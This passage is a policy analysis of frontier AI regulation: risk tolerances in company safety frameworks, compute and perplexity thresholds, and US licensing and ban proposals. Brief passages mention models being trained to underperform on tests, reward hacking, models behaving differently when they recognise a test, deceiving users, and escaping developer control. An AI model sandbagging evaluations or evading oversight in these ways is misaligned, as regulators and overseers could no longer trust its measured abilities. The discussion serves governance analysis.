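| OpenAI | 33% | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | Below 10% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% |
| Cohere | 8% | Below 10% |

The median overall score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall came from not using known methods.

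No company said what probability it would accept for a harm of a given severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but gave no probability. xAI specified more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but did not set a tolerance for loss of control. No company gave a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for users trying to bypass them.

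These scores are for written frameworks, so a careful company with a terse framework scores badly, and a company can score well on promises it later breaks. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Its draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests in July 2025. xAI left the thresholds out of the final version, published in August. Scores also depend on the choice of criteria. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Meta only 5%. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework that came third, which belongs to the Emirati company G42.

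The scores cover Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. The old policy listed cyberattacks as a possible danger but left the threshold undecided. The new one dropped the category, according to Anterola and colleagues, though Anthropic continued to test for it.

### Risk that rises in small steps

Developers increasingly judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds over a baseline. This makes sense when a model only repeats information already available in libraries. But the result depends on the baseline, and companies have used human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and their competitors' models.

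Suppose a model carries a 1 in 10,000 yearly probability of disaster, and each of the next ten releases raises that probability by 10% over the one before. Each increase looks small, but together they multiply the probability by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, to roughly 1 in 3,900. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, would show the full increase. European transport regulators avoid the problem differently, by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, a test that all ten releases would fail.

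The risk that competitors already pose is a particularly awkward baseline. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI had a similar clause. This is reasonable for a single company, since its safeguards achieve less once a rival sells the same capability without them. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

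### A common floor for every developer

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed replacing this patchwork with minimum thresholds that would apply to every company. Developers could still set stricter ones.

For cyberattacks, they first divide the harm into ten pathways. The expected yearly harm from each pathway is *N* × *P* × *h*, where *N* is the yearly number of attempts, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the damage from a success. For phishing and account takeover, for example, they assume 80 million attempts, a 10% success rate and $10,000 in damage per success, which comes to $80 billion a year. They chose the inputs so that the ten pathways add up to $500 billion, an outside estimate of the yearly cost of cybercrime that has a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

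They then estimate the harm from each pathway again, assuming attackers have the AI model, and subtract the baseline to get the harm the model adds. They multiply this by a factor that depends on how the model is released: 1 for public access through the developer's servers, less than 1 for access limited to vetted customers, and possibly more than 1 for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

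Public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) would add an estimated $67.9 billion of harm a year. To get this below $1 billion, the figure in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

The researchers say that most of their inputs are their own guesses. They also leave out the help that AI gives to defenders, although 73% of the estimated harm comes from simple crimes such as phishing, where they think defensive AI is most mature. Removing all of those crimes would still leave about $18 billion. The $1 billion benchmark is a weaker point, because in SB 53 it refers to property damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is mostly a year's worth of small losses. The researchers use the benchmark only as an order of magnitude, so their calculation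 does not establish how much yearly harm the public should tolerate.

Their lowest cyber threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, using a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the small units in which models process text). No model managed this before 2026. In April OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two attempts out of ten and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six, so the common threshold would have applied to both. OpenAI classed its model as High and added safeguards and a trusted-access programme. Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold, so any precautions it took against that risk were outside its formal commitments.

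To keep a single lucky run from tripping the threshold, the researchers require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the method they specify, one success is still enough to put the lower end above zero, however many attempts the model makes. A model whose true success rate is 5% would therefore trip the threshold with 40% probability in ten attempts and 92% in fifty. The researchers want the number of attempts fixed in advance, but whoever fixes it will largely decide how strict the rule is.

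They have not yet found a way to set a threshold for biological weapons. They divide an attack into stages, including planning, obtaining materials, production and delivery, and multiply the chances of success at each. A model that doubles the chance of success in planning at most doubles the overall chance, so an attack can remain very unlikely if production is hard. But there have been too few sophisticated biological attacks in modern history to estimate any of these chances. Anthropic tested how much its models help people write protocols and found a 1.82-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with Opus 4.5, just under the company's warning level of two. Its next model seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and there are no published confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise.

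The threshold for automated AI research is based on the speed of AI progress instead of harm. A company would cross it if a model made AI progress at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months. This reconciles two companies' existing wording. Three months at five times the normal speed produce 15 months' worth of progress, 12 more than usual, and a year at double speed, Anthropic's criterion, also produces 12 extra months. On a composite index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times the earlier trend, well short of five. The threshold is likely to give a late warning because it was deliberately set at a level the companies had already implicitly accepted and it measures progress only after it has happened.

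### Benefits that outweigh the risk

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set a tolerance differently. It would require mitigation "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a frontier model outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The same test had appeared in June in a discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

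One advantage of the test is that it takes a model's benefits into account. A model that speeds up vaccine development might save more lives than it endangers, and a limit on risk alone would leave out the lives saved. The test also leaves room for testing methods to improve. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, praises the bill for setting one public standard without fixing a testing method in law. OpenAI supports independent audits against the standard, though not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

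The bill is less clear about who would weigh the benefits against the risks. Developers would choose the risk thresholds in their own frameworks. Private verifiers would propose methods for judging whether the largest developers' mitigation is acceptable, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license a verifier only after finding its methods adequate. The bill's definitions do not explain what counts as a benefit, and the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names nobody to estimate it. Developers have the sales forecasts and usage data, so they would probably supply much of the evidence.

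Supporters of government control want officials to make the final decision about how much risk is acceptable. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, welcomed the June draft because it would give that decision to a federal body instead of the company. In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the Senate to give the government power to set binding safety standards. But even an independent official would have to decide whose benefits to count. The users and shareholders who gain from a model may not be the people an attack would kill, and the bill's definition does not mention how gains and losses are shared.

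Suppose a model brings benefits worth $100 billion a year and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the test compares expected values, the model passes as long as the yearly probability of disaster is below 10%. Doubling the benefits doubles the permitted probability, so a popular model is allowed to be more dangerous than an unpopular one. The test is also lopsided because it can count every kind of benefit but only catastrophic risk, which leaves out the 500 scattered deaths from an over-reassuring health chatbot.

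The definition also does not require developers to reduce risk further once the benefits outweigh it. A developer that already passed could leave out a $10 million safeguard that would halve the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster, unless the Under Secretary's regulations required it. Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis in general works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to express in money.

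### Limits from reactors and aircraft

British nuclear regulation sets an upper limit on risk that does not rise with a plant's profits. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, taking costs and benefits into account. The US aviation target of one in a billion per flight hour applies to failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely.

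Anyone copying these limits for AI would have to choose the unit carefully. Under a limit of one disaster per billion conversations, a service that handled a billion conversations a day could average one disaster a day. A yearly limit for each model, or for all models together, would avoid this.

Engineers can't watch a reactor for 10,000 years to check that it meets the limit, so they divide a meltdown into smaller failures of pumps, valves and operators, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates. US regulators first applied this method on a large scale in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why it works less well for AI. The method assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, but general-purpose AI works in open-ended settings, its reasoning is opaque and its errors can be hard to spot. Raman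 and colleagues warn that estimates for rare catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. An official-looking figure could then make a guess seem more reliable than it is.

This is a serious objection to trusting any single estimate, but a weaker one to setting a limit, because a legislature can decide how much risk the public will bear before anyone knows how risky a particular model is. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a stated limit, companies still set a risk tolerance through the safeguards they adopt, and outsiders cannot easily see when they relax it.

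A regulator can also work with a range of risk estimates. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and credible estimates for a model run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the regulator can apply the limit to the highest estimate. The developer must then reduce the risk tenfold or find evidence that rules out the higher estimates. This follows the advice of Raman and colleagues to build in safety margins and accept thresholds that are "good, not perfect". However, it would delay some models that are safe and give considerable power to whoever decides which estimates are credible.

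For biological weapons, the range may be so wide that almost no capable model would pass. A legislature could then require particular safeguards without waiting for a probability estimate, or forbid a capability outright. The treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines impose outright bans that don't depend on an estimate of expected deaths.

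## Which developers and models the rules cover

Most AI developers are students, academics and small companies whose models could not plausibly cause a disaster, so a law on frontier AI needs a test to identify the few whose models might. Legislators can base the test on a model's training compute, its measured abilities, the developer's revenue or spending, or how the model is used.

The main American and European texts start with the amount of compute used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the proposed FRONTIER Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

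### Six operations per parameter per token

Engineers can estimate the compute of the first phase of training, called pretraining, from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the units of text it processes. To predict the next token, the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per weight. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight. Many current models use only some of their weights for any one token, and the formula counts only these "active" parameters.

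Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than twice the European threshold and less than a quarter of the American one.

The developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the model will cross a threshold. A regulator can check the developer's claim against the hardware. If 20,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes about 35 days, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 145. Data-centre operators know how many chips a customer used and for how long, but they may not know whether the chips were used to train a model or to answer users' questions, so the regulator would also need the developer's own logs.

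The formula leaves out reinforcement learning. Writing an attempt at a task takes the model about two operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes about six. If the same model writes and learns from 5 trillion tokens of attempts, this adds 8 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the new total of 3.2 × 10²⁵. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cited industry estimates that all training after pretraining makes up 10 to 20% of the total, and many observers expected the share to grow.

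If a law ignored this second phase, developers would have a reason to move work into it. The version of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several harder cases. Developers often train a model on text that another model generated, and the law could either include or exclude the cost of generating that text. Training runs fail and restart. A future model might also keep learning after release, while customers use it.

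A workable rule would count every operation that contributed to the final weights, including those used to generate attempts and synthetic text, and leave out work that the developer threw away. Even so, the count would be too low for a model that learned from a stronger model's answers, because it would omit the operations used to train the stronger model. It could be too high for a start-up that lightly adjusts somebody else's very large open-weight model. The bill's wording doesn't make clear whether the original developer's operations would count towards the start-up's total.

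### From two models to about eighty

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as chips improve and companies spend more. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10²⁵ operations in training, and two had used more than 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 about 165 models will have passed the lower threshold (90% interval: 103 to 306) and about 81 the higher one (45 to 148).

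They first projected the world's total compute for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided that compute among large and small models in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023. The resulting count is worldwide and includes Chinese models that may never be offered in Europe or America, so it overstates the number that any one law would cover. On the other hand, their database contains only notable models, so it leaves some models out.

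If the forecast is roughly right, a model just above 10²⁵ will be ordinary by 2028, and inspectors who have to read its safety documents will have less time for the most advanced models. Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that this threshold would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

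A moving threshold would keep the regulator's workload steady, but a developer could not tell whether it was covered without knowing the size of its rivals' largest training runs, which companies usually keep secret. The threshold would also release a model from the rules whenever somebody trained a much bigger one, even though the older model would be as capable as before.

### Frontier models below the American line

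All of this assumes that the most capable models are the ones that took the most compute to train. The main evidence against that assumption comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), in which Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many of them considerably fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier.

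The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned nearly two years earlier that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs produce more capable models, just as companies were turning to other methods. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, McCandlish concluded from Anthropic's figures that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs may miss capable models on its own. He said it had already left an incident involving the model-hosting site Hugging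 Face outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for models from large developers. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so it expects the change to affect its own models more than theirs.

The FRONTIER Act would require the responsible official to review its thresholds at least every two years and to take account of more efficient algorithms. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower the compute threshold, since developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, but the official could only raise it. Congress would have to pass a new law to lower it, whereas the EU's AI Office can move its threshold in either direction, as Kumar and Manning note.

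The gap matters even for a company the bill already covers. Its safety framework must apply to each of its "frontier models", and a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations is not one. A developer with one model above the line and five capable models just below it could leave those five out of its framework. To notice this, a regulator would have to look at test results and incidents as well as compute reports.

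### Measuring the model itself

Kaplan was answering a proposal that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki suggested that companies track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is another way to express the same quantity.

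OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%. OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics at a loss of around 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of about 47%.

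Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki proposing "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. One advantage over counting operations is that perplexity also falls when a developer finds a better pretraining algorithm, even with no more compute. A member of the evaluation group METR made this point in a personal capacity, in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

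The drawback, which Pachocki concedes, is that loss does not register what a model gains from reasoning at length before it answers. Developers teach this skill mainly through reinforcement learning, after pretraining has ended. Kaplan set the losses of several models beside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

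| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same | 140 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Industry-wide results fit this pattern. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best index score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers began to focus on reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Loss is still informative about pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but fell substantially between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

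Regulators could not yet compare different companies' models by their test losses, because each developer uses its own test data and many split text into tokens differently. Mowshowitz quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, on one exception. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample, split into tokens the same way, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. Regulators could require a shared test like this, but they would need access to each model as it was before reinforcement learning, and companies seldom release that version.

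A developer near a limit would also have reason to make its loss look worse than it should. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, the loss depends on how a developer organises training and formats the test. For instance, a company could exclude from training the kind of code that appears in the test. The model would then predict that code poorly but be just as capable at most other things. A company could also stay within the limit and focus on reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this potentially more dangerous, because flawed scoring can lead to reward hacking.

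Developers can also game limits based on a capability index. Reasoning models do better when they have more time to think, so a developer could allow less time in the official test than its customers get. It could also test the model without the tools that make it most useful, or train it to do badly on the relevant questions. A regulator would have a fair chance of noticing if it ran its own private tests, with generous time and tools, and repeated them after each update. These tests would still miss any dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for. A general index would also cover some harmless models, since a high score in mathematics and coding does not mean that a model can help anyone make a pathogen.

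Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two more objections to using capability to decide whether a law applies. Dangerous abilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, so the law might begin to apply only after the danger had arisen. And if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look. The second objection is weaker where an outside body runs the tests or the developer already must test for another reason. Capability is therefore a better guide to which safeguards a covered company needs than to which companies the law should cover.

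### Rules that follow the use

A legislature can also regulate how people use a model rather than the model itself. Anyone who used AI to screen job applicants would have to meet certain standards, whether the system was a frontier model or a simple scoring program. This approach suits harms that arise from particular uses, such as biased hiring, which falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Rejected applicants can complain, and agencies that already inspect employers or banks can ask how those businesses reached their decisions.

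The difficulty is that almost any activity may count as a use. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI whose decisions materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad.

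Rules on use also work poorly against a model that deceives the people who rely on it, because the developer may have created the problem in training and a customer has little chance of detecting it. These rules do nothing about weights stolen from the developer's servers before anyone has used the model.

### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover companies at the frontier and treat their activities as a whole. In their example, the law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

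Their main argument is that much of the danger does not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run dozens of small models together, each below the compute line, on a task that none could manage alone. Its strongest model might contain no knowledge of how to make pathogens while a weaker one does, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. A rule that covers each large model separately would miss these cases.

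The approach also avoids disputes about what counts as a new model. Developers adjust their models constantly, and a law that requires a report on each new one has to define how large a change makes a model new. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any important abilities it had found in its systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where regulators supervise the institution because its products change quickly and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs, by contrast, change slowly, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

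A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and with so few companies at the frontier, the split would be hard to hide. Spending also leaves evidence in accounts, payrolls and computing contracts, which ordinary auditors know how to read. It is harder to divide the cost of chips that train models at night and serve customers during the day.

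The rule would needlessly cover a rich company that spends a billion dollars on mediocre models. That mistake is tolerable if the duties are mainly reports, which cost little compared with the research budget. Missing a small company with a dangerous model is more serious. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability fell by two-thirds a year, abilities that cost $1 billion to develop today would cost about $37 million in three years, far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this problem. They would still regulate the largest companies, where they expect new kinds of risk to appear first, and would spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure from everyone else's models.

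In its comments on a draft report by California's working group on frontier models, LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that compute thresholds combined with other measures work better for now than a test based on the developer alone. It also expected any fixed threshold to become obsolete and wanted officials to be able to update definitions quickly and easily.

The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers, with more duties at each level. The bill measures revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months:

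| Tier | Training compute | Revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model above 10²⁶ | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | A model above 10²⁶ | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | A model above 10²⁶ | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The bill combines the figures for a company and its affiliates, which makes it harder to avoid the rules by setting up subsidiaries. It also counts development spending regardless of how the company accounts for it. The top tier contains roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. The commentary also notes that the June discussion draft relied on revenue alone, so a well-funded laboratory with no products could have trained frontier models without having any duties. Under the bill, such a laboratory has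 basic duties as soon as it crosses the compute threshold.

A company with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier no matter how much it spent, because the two higher tiers require both revenue and spending. A company that had put $20 billion into AI and sold nothing would not have to publish a safety framework or submit to an annual audit. Congress could close this gap by removing the revenue condition.

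The compute line creates a second gap. A company that spends $10 billion on models that each use slightly less than 10²⁶ operations is outside the bill, though Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would cover it. Kaplan's figures make this case more plausible than it seemed when the sponsors introduced the bill in July. Congress could cover such companies by applying the higher tiers to any company above the spending line and extending those tiers' duties to all of its general-purpose models. The compute line would then cover only smaller developers that train an unusually large model.

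## Disclosure, licensing or prohibition: what permission to require

A furniture maker can sell a new chair without telling the government, and pays damages if the chair collapses. A drug company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Once lawmakers have decided which AI developers a law covers, they have to choose how to treat them, somewhere between these two. American politicians have proposed nearly every arrangement in between and, since September 2026, an outright ban on some models.

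### From no special rule to a ban

| Rule | What the state must know | What it must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule | Nothing about AI in particular | Enforce ordinary law on fraud, hacking and unsafe products |
| Liability after harm | Which model caused which harm | Trace the cause in court and make the developer pay |
| Registration | Who trains or sells covered models | Find developers that have not registered |
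| Disclosure | Which facts matter, and whether the published ones are true | Punish false or missing statements |
| Mandatory testing | Which dangerous abilities to look for | Get access to the model, and run or supervise the tests |
| Licence to release | How safe is safe enough | Judge a finished model promptly and keep unapproved ones off the market |
| Licence to train | What a planned training run is likely to produce | Inspect security and data centres before and during training |
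| Prohibition | Where the forbidden kind of model begins | Detect secret development, eventually abroad as well |

Legislators can combine these rules, and the stricter ones usually depend on the milder. For example, an agency cannot license the developers of large models if it does not know who they are. The American state laws on frontier models consist mainly of disclosure duties. These are a light burden on developers, but they achieve little unless somebody reads the documents and can tell when they are false.

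Liability requires the least foresight from officials, because each developer chooses its own precautions and pays if they fail. It works badly when the damage exceeds what the developer owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion could cause a $1 trillion disaster, and a $10 million safeguard would lower the chance of that disaster by 1 in 10,000. The safeguard saves society $100 million on average, but it saves the company only $5 million, because the company can lose no more than its $50 billion. A company that considered only its own losses would not buy it. Senate negotiators seem to have accepted that liability is not enough on its own. Their September draft combined a legal duty of care with a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

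The biggest step in the table is from mandatory testing to a licence, because it changes what happens when officials do nothing. A developer that only has to test its model may release it unless officials intervene, but one that needs a licence must wait for their approval. An understaffed agency therefore lets dangerous models through under a testing rule and delays safe ones under a licensing rule.

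Anthropic's draft federal bill would still let developers release models by default. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

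### From Altman's agency to the Sanders-Casar ban

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought AI licensing into American politics at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. Asked what he would do first, he proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*). The Washington Times (2023) quotes him suggesting licences for development as well as release. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who also testified, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before wide release and an agency able to recall products. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

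Two months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues compared a licence to release a model with a licence to train one. A licence to release resembles the rules in other dangerous industries, but someone can steal or leak a model before its developer applies for one. A licence to train would let the state check security before training starts and require a risk assessment before each new training run. They thought licensing might become justified if models began to pose severe risks to public safety, but did not claim that the models of 2023 already did.

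In 2025 senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could release a covered model, even as open weights, without complying. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that complied fully could release a model even if its test results were alarming. The bill requires testing at first, but licensing could follow, because within 360 days the department would have to propose a permanent system that includes licensing requirements. Under the U.S. Senate text, the department would also have to develop options, "including potential nationalization",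 in case superintelligence seems likely.

The minimum penalty of $1 million a day is smaller than it sounds. It comes to $365 million a year, about 7% for a company with $5 billion in annual revenue.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026, with a bill that would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the rules would require companies to file plans before development and get approval before public release. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reads the bill as requiring a permit for any work on advanced AI and letting the department's secretary decide what counts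 as advanced. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

The sponsors had trouble defining what they wanted to ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a 3 September summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. By 23 September the wording was "exceeds" and "most domains", according to the sponsors' release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A developer could argue that the second wording permits a model equal to a competent professional in many fields, which the first would clearly have banned. Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity, a capability nobody can safely test directly.

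The bill also bans "precursor" traits, including the capacity to deceive humans. Any fluent chatbot can write a convincing lie, so a literal reading of the ban would cover models already on sale. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raises a similar problem with proposals to pause recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their successors). He wonders whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count.

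One way round the problem is to ban an input to AI development that inspectors can identify much more easily than a superintelligence, such as new data centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt their construction until Congress passed AI safeguards. But the halt would also stop data centres meant for weather forecasts or hospital records, and developers could still train whatever they liked in existing ones.

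Another plan would license companies instead of models. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework of October 2026, which is not yet a bill, would require AI companies to hold a public charter, modeled on those of national banks, and renew it every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that any company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress itself. The framework does not define "AI company".

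None of these plans is close to becoming law. Democrats won both chambers in November and will hold at least 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there. President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry and has encouraged "self-policing", according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026).

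### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Advocates of licensing usually point to industries that already need permission. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses three American agencies as models: the FDA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Whether their methods would suit AI depends on whether an applicant can specify the product, whether failures are discovered, and how much the product changes after approval.

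A drug company tests a compound in the laboratory, on animals and in successively larger human trials, then submits the results for review and applies to sell that compound at a stated dose for a stated disease. An AI developer can specify its product even more exactly, since the weights are a file and every copy is identical, but it cannot specify what the product will be used for. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, conceded that OpenAI could not anticipate every beneficial use, abuse or failure of its models. Doctors also prescribe drugs for unapproved purposes, but those purposes vary far less than the uses of an AI model, which may turn out to include writing malware.

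Drug trials miss rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 74% chance of seeing no case, so the FDA keeps collecting reports after approval. Testers of AI can run far more trials. If a model passes a million test runs without a failure, its true failure rate on such tasks is probably below three in a million. At that rate, a service handling 100 million similar requests a day could still fail 300 times a day. Unlike drugs, AI models also have users who try to make them fail, and they may behave differently if they recognise a test. The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, quoted in Biometric Update, wants AI to be tested before release and harms to be reported afterwards, as with drugs.

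The comparison with drugs is weakest on how often the product changes. An approved drug stays the same for decades, and the FDA aims to complete a standard review in about ten months after accepting an application. OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 between April and November 2026. The FDA's rules for medical devices that contain AI partly address this problem. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them, and once the agency accepts the plan, changes within it need no new application. This works for a scanner whose maker expects to retrain it on more images, but it would work less well for a frontier developer, which often learns what a new version can do only after training it.

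The FAA issues a type certificate to approve an aircraft's design and a production certificate to allow the manufacturer to build copies of it. AI needs only the equivalent of a type certificate, because copying a model's weights introduces no defects. Air crashes are hard to hide, and independent investigators examine them with the help of flight recorders. But when a model helps somebody plan a crime, there is no physical evidence of the model's role, and often only the developer has the logs.

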